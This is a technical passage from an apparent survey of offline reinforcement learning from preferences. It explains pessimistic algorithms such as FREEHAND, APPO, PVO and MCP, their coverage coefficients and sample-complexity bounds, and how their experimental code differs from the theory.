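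A policy that copied π_ref perfectly would have the same guarantee without learning any rewards, so the guarantee is a minimum standard and doesn't show improvement over π_ref. In practice, the learner must also estimate E_ref[r] by averaging over recorded trajectories, which adds an error of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) to the bound.

A poorly covered reference can make pessimism harmful. In the opening example, suppose Z won its only comparison and the designer chose Z as the reference. Z's lead over itself is always zero, while X could plausibly trail Z by 2.1, so the pessimistic learner would choose Z. The guarantee that it does no worse than Z would hold but be useless. For the reference vector v in the linear method, Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data.

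### Why the guarantee holds

The main theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with any target policy π_t. Let G(π, r) = J(π; r) − E_ref[r] be the lead of policy π over the reference under r, and let G_min(π) be its smallest value over the confidence set. The proof has five steps:

1. **The confidence set is reliable.** With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true reward function r\*, and every function in it has a mean squared error of at most c · κ² · ln(N(1/n)/δ)/n on the reward gaps of pairs like the recorded ones. The previous section explained why.
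2. **The reference cancels.** The loss J(π_t; r\*) − J(π̂; r\*) equals G(π_t, r\*) − G(π̂, r\*), because both leads subtract the same reference value.
3. **Pessimism doesn't overestimate the learned policy.** Since r\* is in the set, G(π̂, r\*) is at least G_min(π̂). The loss is therefore at most G(π_t, r\*) − G_min(π̂).
4. **The learned policy has the best worst case.** FREEHAND chose π̂ to maximise G_min, so G_min(π̂) is at least G_min(π_t). The loss is therefore at most G(π_t, r\*) − G_min(π_t), the amount by which pessimism underestimates the target.
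5. **Coverage limits the underestimate.** Let r′ be the function in the set that is least favourable to the target. The underestimate is the average error of r′ on the gap between a target trajectory and a reference trajectory. A concentrability coefficient C_r limits how large this error can be compared with the root-mean-square error on recorded pairs, which step 1 bounds.

The result is

J(π_t; r\*) − J(π̂; r\*) ≤ √(c · C_r² · κ² · ln(N(1/n)/δ) / n).

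Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, so κ² is about 26, and take C_r = 2, ln(N(1/n)/δ) = 10 and c = 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the loss is at most 0.32. Reducing this bound to 0.032 takes about a million comparisons. For linear rewards, the theorem recovers the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

The bound does not depend on how well the data cover π̂, which matters because nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will return. If the learner maximised the single estimate r̂, step 3 would fail, and the loss could also include the amount by which r̂ overestimates π̂. That amount tends to be large, because a policy is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. In the opening example, the estimate for Z was too high by 4. Ruling out such errors would require data that cover every policy the learner might choose, whereas pessimism needs only data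 that cover the target.

### What pessimism gives up

Pessimism does worse than greedy learning in some problems. If Z were truly better than Y by 2, and so better than X by 1, it would win its single comparison 88% of the time. The greedy learner would usually choose Z, and its expected loss would be about 0.12. The pessimistic learner would still choose X and lose 1 every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because C_r is large when the target is Z, and the guarantee is useful only against targets that the data cover well.

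Even a cautious designer might prefer to minimise the worst plausible loss relative to the best option, which Jiang and Xie point out differs from maximising the worst plausible return. Suppose one option is certain to earn 0 and another earns an unknown amount between −1 and 1. A pessimistic learner takes the certain option and loses 1 if the other is worth 1. Always taking the uncertain option also risks a loss of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin limits the expected loss to 0.5, but lowers the worst plausible expected return from 0 to −0.5. The choice of criterion therefore depends on whether the designer is more concerned about bad outcomes or missed opportunities.

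### When the dynamics are unknown

The basic version of FREEHAND assumes the dynamics are known, so it can calculate the distribution of trajectories under any policy. If the dynamics are unknown, Zhan and colleagues have the learner estimate them from the same trajectories, without using the judge's answers. For each step h, the learner fits a model of the next state given the current state and action by maximum likelihood, and keeps every model that fits nearly as well as the best one. It then evaluates each policy under the least favourable combination of reward function and dynamics. It still calculates the reference value directly from the reference trajectories.

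The loss bound gains a second term,

H · r_max · √(c · C_P² · ln(H · N_P/δ) / n),

where r_max is the largest possible return, N_P measures the size of the classes of transition models, and C_P measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the target policy visits at each step. To derive this term, Zhan and colleagues replace the true dynamics with the estimated dynamics one step at a time. Each replacement changes the target's expected return by at most r_max times the average error in that step's transition probabilities. With a horizon of 20, returns up to 1 and an average error of 0.01 per step, the total change is at most 0.2. The learner needs only a model of single steps, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

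The safety guarantee becomes approximate because, under incorrect dynamics, the predicted return of π_ref no longer matches the average return of the reference trajectories. π_ref's worst plausible lead can therefore fall below zero, and the learned policy can then be worse than π_ref by up to the second term. If π_ref generated half of the trajectories, C_P is at most √2 for this comparison, and the shortfall disappears as n grows.

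### When the judge compares actions

For the comparisons of single actions described in the previous section, Zhan and colleagues use a simpler method that involves no confidence set or worst case. The learner has n comparisons for each step and uses maximum likelihood to estimate each action's advantage, meaning how its expected return compares with that of the best action in that state. It then takes the action with the highest estimated advantage.

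Pessimism is difficult to apply here. As Zhu and colleagues explain, a pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on each candidate policy's return. The judge compares actions assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, so the answers don't show what happens if the agent continues with some other policy. Zhu and colleagues could therefore prove a guarantee only for data that cover all feature directions well.

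Zhan and colleagues assume good coverage only in the states that the optimal policy visits, but in those states the comparisons must include every action often enough. This requirement excludes cases like the opening example, where one option was compared only once. The requirement may still be practical, because a designer often can't control which states arise but can choose which actions the judge compares.

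Their guarantee also assumes that near-ties are rare. For any given action, the probability that the optimal policy reaches a state where that action is worse than the best one by less than α must be at most (α/α₀)^β. A larger β means fewer near-ties. If β is infinite, every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least α₀, which is called a hard margin.

The greedy learner can choose a wrong action for two reasons: the true gap is smaller than α, or the estimated gap is wrong by at least α. The margin assumption limits the probability of a small gap to (α/α₀)^β. If e is the mean squared error of the estimated gaps, the probability of a large error is at most e/α². Choosing α to balance these limits gives a total of order e^(β/(β+2)). Since e shrinks like 1/n, the loss bound shrinks like n^(−β/(β+2)):

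| β | Loss bound shrinks like | Increase in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 6 | n^(−3/4) | 2.5 times |
| Infinite | 1/n | 2 times |

The rate is therefore better than the usual 1/√n only if β is above 2. With a hard margin, reaching a loss of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, the bound contains a factor of 1/α₀², which is 100 if α₀ is 0.1. If all other factors were 1, the bound would be 100/n, which falls below 1/√n only after 10,000 comparisons.

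## What the recorded data must cover

FREEHAND's guarantee depends on C_r, one of several concentrability coefficients that measure coverage. It matters which coefficient a guarantee contains, because with a long horizon one can be 2 and another a million for the same data.

### Steps, trajectories and reward functions

The per-step coefficient is

C_st = max_{h,s,a} d_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where d_h(s, a) is the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) is the same probability in the data. Suppose the target brakes at an icy corner in 30% of its episodes and the recorded trajectories do so in 10%. The ratio for that state and action is 3, and C_st is the largest such ratio. It is infinite if the target ever does something that the data never contain at that step.

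The per-trajectory coefficient makes the same comparison for complete trajectories:

C_tr = max_τ d(τ) / μ(τ).

C_tr is never smaller than C_st, because the probability of a state and action is a sum over all the trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of sums can't exceed the largest ratio of their corresponding terms. It can be far larger. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions each, and the data contain the target's action half the time at every step, independently of the other steps. C_st is then 2. But a recorded trajectory matches the target at all 20 steps with probability 1/2²⁰, so C_tr is about a million. A dataset of 10,000 trajectories has about a 1% chance of containing even one such trajectory.

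The coefficient C_r, which Zhan and colleagues introduced for FREEHAND, also takes into account which reward functions the learner considers. For a candidate reward function r, let e_r be its error in the reward gap between two trajectories. Then C_r is the largest value, over all candidates, of

(average e_r between target and reference trajectories) / (root-mean-square e_r on recorded pairs),

or zero if this is never positive. Coverage is therefore poor only if some candidate fits the recorded pairs well and still misjudges the target.

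For the delivery robot, 99% of the recorded pairs differed by one kilometre in length and 1% differed in whether the parcel arrived intact. With linear rewards, C_r is at most about 1 for a target that differs from the reference by one kilometre, and at most 10 for one that differs in whether the parcel arrives intact. If the target follows a route that no recorded trajectory took, C_tr is infinite but C_r doesn't change, because the learner can judge the new route by its length.

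If the data distribution also serves as the reference, C_r is at most √C_tr. How far below this limit it falls depends on the class of reward functions:

| Coefficient | Value in the 20-step example |
|---|---|
| C_st | 2 |
| C_tr | 1,048,576 |
| C_r, if the reward can be any function of the trajectory | 724 |
| C_r, if the reward is a sum over steps | 3.2 |

FREEHAND's sample size contains C_r², so assuming that rewards add up over steps reduces this factor from about 524,000 to 10.

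When the judge compares single actions, Zhan and colleagues use another coefficient, which is at most the product of three ratios. The first measures how well the data cover the states that the optimal policy visits. The second measures how often one action in each pair is optimal, and the third measures how often the other action takes each possible value. Suppose each of these states appears in the data at least half as often as the optimal policy visits it, one action is optimal at least a quarter of the time, and the other is uniform over four actions. Then the coefficient is at most 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 for any horizon.

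### One policy or every policy

All these coefficients depend on the target policy. Single-policy coverage means the coefficient is small for one target, usually the optimal policy. All-policy coverage means it is small for every policy the learner might return.

In the example that introduced pessimism, the data had 1,000 comparisons of X with Y and one of Z with Y. X fills about half of the 2,002 places in these comparisons and Z fills one, so the ratio is about 2 for a policy that always chooses X and about 2,000 for a policy that always chooses Z. The data therefore cover the best option, X, but not every option, which is why the greedy learner could fail and the pessimistic one didn't.

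All-policy coverage is difficult to achieve because no dataset can bring the all-policy value of C_st below the coverability coefficient C_cov from the online setting, which can be large. Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable even under pessimism. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites a lower bound of order C_st/ε² trajectories, where C_st is measured for the optimal policy. This bound holds even for learners that observe every reward.

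### Data that cover every step and reveal nothing

Learners that see every reward usually need a small C_st. Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_st isn't sufficient for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, even if the return is a sum over steps.

Their example has one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. In every recorded trajectory, exactly one of the last two actions is a₂, and all earlier actions are a₁. Only the last two steps carry rewards. Under one possible reward function, a₁ earns 1 at each of them and a₂ earns 0. Under the other, a₂ earns 1 and a₁ earns 0. If the two kinds of recorded trajectory are equally common, the possibilities are:

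| Last two actions | Share of the data | Return if a₁ is rewarded | Return if a₂ is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a₁, a₂ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| a₂, a₁ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| a₂, a₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears half the time at each of the last two steps, so C_st is 2 for the optimal policy under either reward function. But every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both functions, so every comparison is a fair coin flip and the answers contain no information about which function is correct.

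The best possible return is 2 under either function. For any policy, the expected returns under the two functions add up to 2, so its losses also add up to 2, and it must lose at least 1 under one of them. Neither more comparisons nor pessimism helps. FREEHAND would choose a policy with a return of 1 under both functions, such as a₁ followed by a₂. That policy does as well as the recorded trajectories but still loses 1. The two functions match on every recorded pair but differ on the target, so C_r is infinite and FREEHAND's guarantee gives no finite bound.

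Total returns would be equally useless here, since they are all 1, but a learner given the reward at each step could identify the correct function from a single trajectory. Zhan and colleagues describe this as the first proof that offline learning from trajectory preferences is harder than offline learning from observed rewards.

They also prove a lower bound in terms of C_tr. Among problems where C_tr is at most C, there are some in which every learner loses at least a constant times

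min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)).

FREEHAND's upper bound also grows like √(C_tr/n), so without further assumptions C_tr is nearly the right measure. If C_tr is a million, reducing the loss to 0.1 can take on the order of 100 million comparisons.

### Why per-step coverage is often enough

Jia and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They show that for data with only a total reward for each trajectory, a small C_st is sufficient, at the price of some powers of the horizon H. Their main tool is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f be any function of state and action with values between −1 and 1, and let f(τ) be its sum over a trajectory. For a target policy π and a behaviour policy μ,

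E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · C_st · E_μ[f(τ)²],

where c is a constant up to logarithmic factors.

To use the lemma, let f be the difference between the true and estimated rewards at each step. Fitting the totals makes f(τ) small on recorded trajectories, and the lemma then bounds f(τ) on the target's trajectories. This isn't obvious, because an error of +0.5 at one step could cancel an error of −0.5 at another on every recorded trajectory, while the target's trajectories might contain only the positive errors.

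The proof rules this out by using the Markov property. If the behaviour policy depends only on the current state, then what happens before and after that state is independent given the state. The variance of the total error, given the state, is therefore the sum of the variances of the earlier and later errors. If the total hardly varies, neither part can vary much, so an early error can cancel a later one only if it is nearly the same however the agent reached the state.

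For most states in the data, the error accumulated on the way to a state is nearly the same whichever route leads there. The exceptions must be rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most C_st times as often as the data does. The target policy can therefore join the beginning of one recorded trajectory to the end of another without accumulating a large error.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, a paper mainly about training language models to reason, simplified the proof and reduced the dependence on H. Ren and Xie adapted the improved lemma to comparisons, where only differences in return matter:

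(E_π[f(τ)] − E_μ[f(τ)])² ≤ H · C_st · Var_μ(f(τ)).

This version follows in three steps:

1. For each state and action, let A_h(s, a) be the amount by which taking action a in state s at step h changes the expected remaining error, compared with following μ. Under μ, the effects of successive actions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The variance of f(τ) is therefore at least the sum over steps of E_μ[A_h²].
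2. The target's average error minus the data's average error is the sum over steps of E_π[A_h], the average effect of the target's actions.
3. At each step, E_π[A_h]² is at most E_π[A_h²], which is at most C_st · E_μ[A_h²]. The square of a sum of H terms is at most H times the sum of their squares, which gives the factor H.

The behaviour policy must be Markov so that A_h depends only on the current state and action. Otherwise the expected remaining error would also depend on the history, and the third step would need a ratio between whole histories. The target policy doesn't have to be Markov.

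In the 20-step example, let d_h be half the difference between the errors for the two actions at step h. The variance of the total error in the data is the sum of the d_h², and the target's error exceeds the average by the sum of the d_h. This excess is largest relative to the standard deviation when all the d_h equal the same number d. The excess is then 20d and the standard deviation is √20 · d, so the excess is at most √20, or about 4.5, times the standard deviation. A bound based on C_tr would allow about 1,000 times.

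Errors in the reward gap between the two trajectories in a recorded pair are √2 times as large as this standard deviation, which gives the C_r of 3.2 in the table. More generally, if the reference and both trajectories in every pair come from the same Markov policy, C_r is at most √(H · C_st / 2). FREEHAND's guarantee then depends on per-step coverage, provided that the reward is a sum over steps.

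### From total rewards to standard algorithms

Jia and colleagues use the lemma to convert data with total rewards into data with a reward at each step. Their method splits the dataset in two, fits a reward function to the totals in the first half by least squares, and uses it to fill in the missing rewards in the second half. Any standard offline algorithm can then learn from the second half. This simple version requires all-policy coverage, because it fixes one reward function before the algorithm has chosen a policy. A pessimistic version, which fits a separate reward function for each policy, requires only that the data cover the optimal policy.

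For comparisons, they replace least squares with maximum likelihood. The average error in the gap between two policies' trajectories is then at most of order

H^1.5 · V · e^(2V) · √(C_st · ln(N/δ) / n),

where V is the largest possible return, N measures the size of the class they consider, and C_st is the larger of the two policies' coefficients. The dependence on V is severe. For V = 10, V · e^(2V) is about 4.9 billion, whereas κ, which plays the same role in FREEHAND's bound on the loss, is about 22,000. Jia and colleagues attribute the exponential factor to the Bradley–Terry model and not to their analysis, although SE-POPO avoids it online by choosing its own comparisons.

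They conclude that if learning from final outcomes works worse in practice than learning from step-by-step feedback, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the data. This conclusion holds only up to powers of H, which can be large, and depends on the behaviour policy being Markov.

### Why the two results don't conflict

Zhan and colleagues' hard dataset can't come from a single Markov policy. In the dataset, the last action is a₂ exactly when the one before it was a₁. With only one state, a Markov policy must choose these two actions independently, even if its probabilities change from step to step.

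If a Markov policy chooses each action half the time at both steps, C_st is still 2, but all four combinations appear equally often. The difference between the two candidate returns is 2 for a₁, a₁, zero for the two mixed combinations and −2 for a₂, a₂. Its mean square is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2 in the data and 4 on the target's trajectory. The ratio of the second to the first is 2, within the limit of H · C_st = 4 for these two steps, but in the original data it was 4/0. The comparisons are now informative too, because the judge prefers a₁, a₁ to a₂, a₂ with probability 88% if a₁ is the rewarded action and 12% if a₂ is.

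Zhan and colleagues also let the two kinds of recorded trajectory have unequal shares, 1/C and 1 − 1/C, which makes C_st equal to C when C is at least 2. If a Markov policy takes each action as often at each step but independently, the ratio of mean squares becomes C²/(2(C − 1)). For C = 10 the ratio is about 5.6, so learning gets harder as coverage worsens but remains possible.

The exception matters in practice because mixing two Markov policies can produce the hard dataset. Suppose one robot always ends with a₁, a₂ and another always ends with a₂, a₁. Each robot follows a Markov policy, but their pooled records are exactly Zhan and colleagues' data. So a designer who combines trajectories from several controllers can't rely on the lemma just because each controller looks only at the current state.

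Adding the previous action to the state would make the pooled data Markov, but it would also make C_st infinite, because the optimal policy that repeats a₁ would take a₁ in the state "the previous action was a₁", and the data never contain that state-action pair. Language models are an extreme case because their state is all the text so far, which makes C_st essentially the same as C_tr.

### The cost of one label per trajectory

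Ren and Xie measured more precisely how much is lost when per-step rewards are missing. In their main setting, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the data are n trajectories from a Markov policy, each with a single label between 0 and H. The label may be noisy, but its average equals the trajectory's total reward.

Their algorithm, outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic (OPAC), starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly and repeats two steps:

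1. It chooses a value function and a reward function together, minimising the current policy's estimated advantage over the recorded behaviour plus the same two kinds of penalty as in the outcome-based online algorithm described earlier, for inconsistency and for poor fit. The online algorithm was optimistic because it maximised the predicted return, whereas minimising makes OPAC's evaluation pessimistic.
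2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(value/η), where η controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

After K rounds, the agent picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Unlike FREEHAND, OPAC doesn't search over all policies or need to know the dynamics. But its first step is a joint search over two function classes, and the proof assumes that the learner can find the exact minimum. It also assumes that the classes contain the true rewards and suitable value functions, and satisfy the completeness condition described in the online setting, for every candidate reward function.

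With enough rounds, OPAC comes within ε of the best policy using a number of trajectories of order

H⁴ · C_st / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where C_st concerns only the best policy. Ren and Xie also prove that some problems with C_st = 2 require order H⁴/ε² trajectories, whatever the algorithm. They compare this with a known lower bound of order H³/ε² for learners that see every reward, and describe the additional factor of H as the price of compressing H rewards into one label.

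The hard problem is a chain of H steps with two actions each. At every step, one action has a higher average reward by a small margin Δ, and the actions in the data were chosen at random. Each trajectory's label is either 0 or H, with a mean equal to the trajectory's expected total reward. Identifying the better action at a given step means detecting a difference of Δ in the average label when labels have a standard deviation of about H/2, which takes about H²/Δ² trajectories. Choosing the worse action at many steps lowers the expected total reward by about HΔ, so reducing the loss to ε requires detecting margins of about ε/H, which takes about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

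For H = 20 and Δ = 0.05, that is about 160,000 trajectories. If the learner saw a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, with the correct mean, it would need only about 400, because each reward is much less noisy than the label. The two requirements therefore differ by a factor of H² in this problem. The single factor of H comes from comparing the hardest problems for each kind of feedback, and the known hard cases for per-step rewards are difficult for other reasons.

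Most of the data is needed because the labels are noisy. If each label were the exact total, every trajectory would give the learner one linear equation, and about 20 trajectories would usually be enough to solve for all 20 steps. The lower bound therefore applies to labels that are correct only on average, such as a success or failure whose probability depends on the quality of the whole trajectory, and not to an accurately recorded score.

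### What the constants hide for preferences

For comparisons, OPAC fits the reward function by maximum likelihood and otherwise works in the same way. Ren and Xie describe the result as having the same leading dependence on horizon and coverage, up to constants of the preference model. The main constant, α_C, multiplies the sample size by 1 + 1/α_C, where

1/α_C = (2/γ²) · (e^(γH) + 2 + e^(−γH)).

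Here the win probability is the sigmoid of γ times the gap in return, so γ measures how steep the judge's preferences are. Like κ, 1/α_C grows exponentially with the range of returns, which is H here. With γ = 1 and H = 20, it multiplies the sample size by about 970 million.

The problem remains with a less decisive judge. If γ is very small, the exponential adds little, but 1/γ² is large because the answers are close to coin flips. 1/α_C is smallest when γ is about 2.4/H, where it is about 4.6H², or 1,800 for H = 20. The bound on the number of comparisons therefore grows at least like H⁶ for any γ, rather than like H⁴. It is unclear how much of this increase is unavoidable, because the lower bound of order H⁴/ε² is for scalar labels.

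### When every step has to succeed

All the positive results about per-step coverage assume that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Some tasks don't fit this assumption. For example, a single invalid step makes a whole mathematical proof invalid. Ren and Xie study the case where a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that offline learning can require on the order of 2^H trajectories in this case, even with deterministic dynamics and C_st = 2.

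The problem is another chain with two actions per step. One action at each step succeeds, and the data choose at random. A label of 1 appears only if a trajectory contains the correct action at all H steps, which has probability 2^(−H). All other trajectories have the same label, 0, whether they contain one mistake or 20. The expected loss is at least

¼ · (1 − n · 2^(1−H)),

so bringing it below 1/8 takes more than 2^(H−2) trajectories. This is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. A learner that saw whether each step succeeded would know the whole solution after one trajectory.

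If the judge cares only about complete success, the answer depends only on whether each trajectory succeeded, so n comparisons give at most as much information as 2n success labels. Both trajectories almost always fail, in which case the judge picks one at random with equal probability.

Ren and Xie identify conditions under which learning from such combined outcomes is still feasible. One condition is that different per-step rewards must lead to noticeably different outcomes in the data. They measure this with a coefficient, defined as the largest ratio of the squared difference between two sets of per-step rewards to the squared difference between the resulting outcomes. In the chain, reversing the correct action at one step changes the outcome of only two of the 2^H possible trajectories, so the coefficient is at least 2^(H−1). Their other coefficient measures how much information about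 rewards remains when the algorithm calculates values backwards from the last step. If both coefficients are moderate and the outcome can be calculated step by step in a suitable form, a generalised version of OPAC needs only polynomially many trajectories.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the return is an ordinary sum of rewards, the first coefficient can be infinite, since adding 0.1 to every reward at one step and subtracting 0.1 at another leaves all totals unchanged. Sums are still learnable, because such a change affects every policy equally. The all-success chain also becomes learnable if the judge gives partial credit, so that preferences depend on how many steps succeeded. The return is then a sum again, and comparing two failed trajectories with different numbers of mistakes provides useful information.

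## Offline algorithms that can be run, and how they perform

FREEHAND's guarantee assumes that, for any policy, the learner can find the least favourable reward function in the confidence set. If rewards are linear, a formula gives this function. If the reward function is a neural network, the confidence set is an irregular region in a space with thousands of dimensions, and no known method reliably finds the least favourable function in it. The learner would also have to repeat the search for every policy it evaluates and, if the dynamics are unknown, search a second confidence set at the same time.

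### Replacing the confidence set with a penalty

A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a price. Instead of excluding every reward function whose log-likelihood is more than ζ below the highest, the learner may pick any reward function r but pays for a poor fit. For each policy π, it solves

min over r of G(π, r) + λ · (L(r̂) − L(r)),

where G(π, r) is the policy's lead over the reference under r, r̂ is the best-fitting reward function, and λ is the price of each unit of lost log-likelihood. Since there is no longer a boundary to respect, the learner can use gradient steps, which are small changes to the network's weights in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

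The penalty weight is hard to choose. In the earlier example with options X, Y and Z, where Z won its only comparison, a slack of 2 gave Z a worst plausible lead of −1.9 over Y. A penalty weight of 1.15 gives the same lead. For X, which had 1,000 comparisons, the same slack corresponds to a weight of only about 0.035. A learner that uses the same weight for every policy therefore solves a different problem from FREEHAND.

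### APPO: a game between a policy and a reward function

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that a likelihood penalty without the right multiplier loses the statistical guarantee. They penalise a different quantity:

E(r) = average over recorded pairs of |(r(A) − r(B)) − (r̂(A) − r̂(B))|.

Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO) sets up a two-player game between a policy and a reward function r. The policy maximises the difference between its expected return under r and that of the behaviour policy. The reward function minimises this difference plus λ · E(r), where E(r) measures how much the reward gaps under r differ from those under the estimated reward r̂.

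Calculating the lead would normally require running the policy. APPO avoids this by searching over value functions instead of reward functions. A value function f and a policy imply a reward for each step, equal to the value of the current action minus the expected value at the next step. If f gives the current action a value of 5 and the expected value at the next step is 4, the implied reward is 1. Under these implied rewards, the policy's lead is the average of f(policy's action) − f(recorded action) over the recorded states at each step, summed over steps, which the learner can estimate from the data.

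APPO needs M labelled pairs of trajectories and N unlabelled pairs, all from the same behaviour policy. It fits r̂ and a model of the dynamics by maximum likelihood, starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly, and repeats two steps for T rounds:

1. It finds the value function that minimises the current policy's lead plus λ · E, using the implied rewards in E.
2. It updates the policy by the same multiplicative rule as OPAC, using f as the value.

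The final policy picks one of the T policies at random for each episode.

The guarantee requires λ to be slightly larger than C_tr, the per-trajectory coefficient for the optimal policy π\*. Let π_t be the policy in round t and r_t the reward function that the game sets against it. The argument has four steps:

1. Replacing r̂ with r_t lowers the lead of π\* by at most λ · E(r_t), because the distortion on the trajectories of π\* is at most C_tr times the distortion on recorded pairs.
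2. Since r_t minimises the lead of π_t plus the penalty, G(π_t, r_t) + λ · E(r_t) is at most G(π_t, r\*) + λ · E(r\*), up to estimation error.
3. When these two inequalities are combined, λ · E(r_t) cancels. The loss of π_t is then at most G(π\*, r_t) − G(π_t, r_t), plus terms that shrink as r̂ approaches the true reward function r\*.
4. The multiplicative update makes the average of G(π\*, r_t) − G(π_t, r_t) over the rounds shrink like 1/√T.

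To come within ε of the optimal policy, APPO needs on the order of C_tr² κ² H/ε² labelled pairs, which is comparable to FREEHAND's requirement. It also needs on the order of R⁴H⁵/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs, where R is the largest possible return. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labelled pairs and 16 times as many unlabelled pairs. The unlabelled requirement grows like 1/ε⁴ because each policy depends on the value functions from all earlier rounds. The proof therefore has to cover more possible policies as the number of rounds T grows, and T itself grows like 1/ε².

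The classes must contain the true reward function, the true dynamics, and the value function of every policy under every candidate reward function. APPO doesn't need known dynamics or a confidence set, but its guarantee requires setting λ above C_tr, which is usually unknown and can be very large.

### PVO: fitting values to comparisons directly

In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) dropped the game. Preference-based Value Optimization (PVO) takes the same data and fits r̂ and the dynamics in the same way. It then finds the single value function f that minimises

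Σ over pairs of [(r_f(A) − r_f(B)) − (r̂(A) − r̂(B))]²,

where r_f is the reward that f implies if the agent takes the highest-valued action at every later step. The output is the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest f. There are no rounds and no λ to choose.

Kang and Oh call this the value alignment loss. The usual temporal-difference loss penalises the squared difference between f and "reward plus next value" at every step. That makes sense when the learner observes each reward, but comparisons only determine differences between trajectory totals, so the estimated reward for a single step may be far off. Suppose the per-step differences that the temporal-difference loss squares are +0.5 and −0.5 at two steps of one trajectory and zero everywhere else on both trajectories. The temporal-difference loss is positive, while the value alignment loss is zero because the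 differences sum to zero on each trajectory. Kang and Oh hypothesise that the usual loss passes errors in individual rewards from one step to the next and can amplify them, whereas theirs spreads them over the trajectory.

PVO's theorem gives a rate of 1/ε² for both labelled and unlabelled pairs, which improves on APPO's 1/ε⁴, but it requires all-policy coverage, meaning that the data must cover the greedy policy of every value function in the class. PVO needs this coverage because it has no pessimism, so its loss also depends on the error of r_f on the learned policy's own trajectories. With a horizon of 1, f is a reward function and PVO reduces to greedy maximum likelihood, so it would choose Z in the earlier example whenever Z won its one comparison.

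Kang and Oh also added the value alignment loss to a variant of APPO and proved a guarantee for the resulting algorithm, so the loss can be combined with pessimism.

### Model-based Conservative Planning

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the game but removed the value function. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), takes recorded comparisons and a reference distribution, and solves

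max over π, min over r and P of J(π; r, P) − E_ref[r] + λ₁ · E(r) + λ₂ · E₂(P).

P is a model of the dynamics, J(π; r, P) is the policy's expected return in that model, and E₂ measures how much P and the best-fitting model disagree about the recorded transitions. The objective is the same as FREEHAND's, but with penalties in place of both confidence sets. In each round, MCP finds the least favourable r and P for the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that lead to high returns under that r and P. Like APPO, it returns a policy chosen at random from those of all rounds.

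The amount of data needed grows like 1/ε², and the classes only have to contain the true reward function and dynamics. Wang and Zhou describe MCP as needing only partial coverage, meaning that the data cover the target policy, but their bound also contains a coefficient M_P. This is the largest ratio between the dynamics model's error on the state-action pairs that the algorithm's own policies visit and its error on the data. If training passes through policies that the data cover poorly, M_P can be very large, which makes the bound useless. The recommended λ₂ also depends on M_P, which nobody can know before running the algorithm.

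A proven version of the guarantee applies to environments where each state variable depends on only a few others, such as a network of loosely connected machines. It measures coverage separately for each small group of variables, so the data don't have to contain every combination of all the variables.

| | APPO | PVO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes must contain | Rewards, dynamics, value functions | Rewards, dynamics, value functions | Rewards, dynamics |
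| Data must cover | Optimal policy | Every greedy policy | Target policy and policies visited in training |
| Labelled pairs | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Data for the dynamics | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Pessimism | Yes | No | Yes |

All three theorems also assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its objective. With neural networks, gradient steps may stop short of that minimum, so the algorithms can be run, but their guarantees may not hold.

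### How far the code matches the theorems

The experiments used simplified versions of all three algorithms. These versions compare 25-step segments instead of whole trajectories, and the APPO and PVO code also discounts future rewards.

APPO's code has no model of the dynamics. Where the theorem uses the expected value of the next state, the code uses the next state recorded in the data. The code also trains the policy by gradient steps, with a bonus for varied actions, and uses the same fixed penalty weight for every task instead of one based on C_tr.

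A more important difference between PVO's code and its theorem is that the code builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that learns values only from recorded actions. The policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high estimated advantage. This keeps it close to the data, so the code is cautious even though the theorem's algorithm is greedy. Good results from the code are therefore weak evidence that pessimism is unnecessary. The code also leaves out the dynamics model, but this matters little. When Kang and Oh added one, average success changed by about two percentage points or less in each of four settings, rising in two and falling in two.

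MCP's code trains seven neural networks to learn the dynamics and keeps the best five. It simulates only two steps ahead, adds a term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions, and returns the last policy instead of a random mixture. Wang and Zhou adjusted the weights for each dataset.

The theorems also can't explain why the 500 or 1,000 labels used in the experiments are enough. The reward networks limit the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, so the total rewards of two 25-step segments can differ by up to 50. For the sigmoid, κ is then about 5 × 10²¹, and the number of labels the bounds require includes a factor of κ².

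### Results on simulated robot tasks

The main test for all three is Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or closing a box. The data come from the training runs of agents that learned online from true rewards and reached about 50% success. Each of the eight datasets has between 300,000 and 2.4 million steps. Other researchers had assembled them so that a learner given random or constant rewards fails, which is not true of every offline benchmark.

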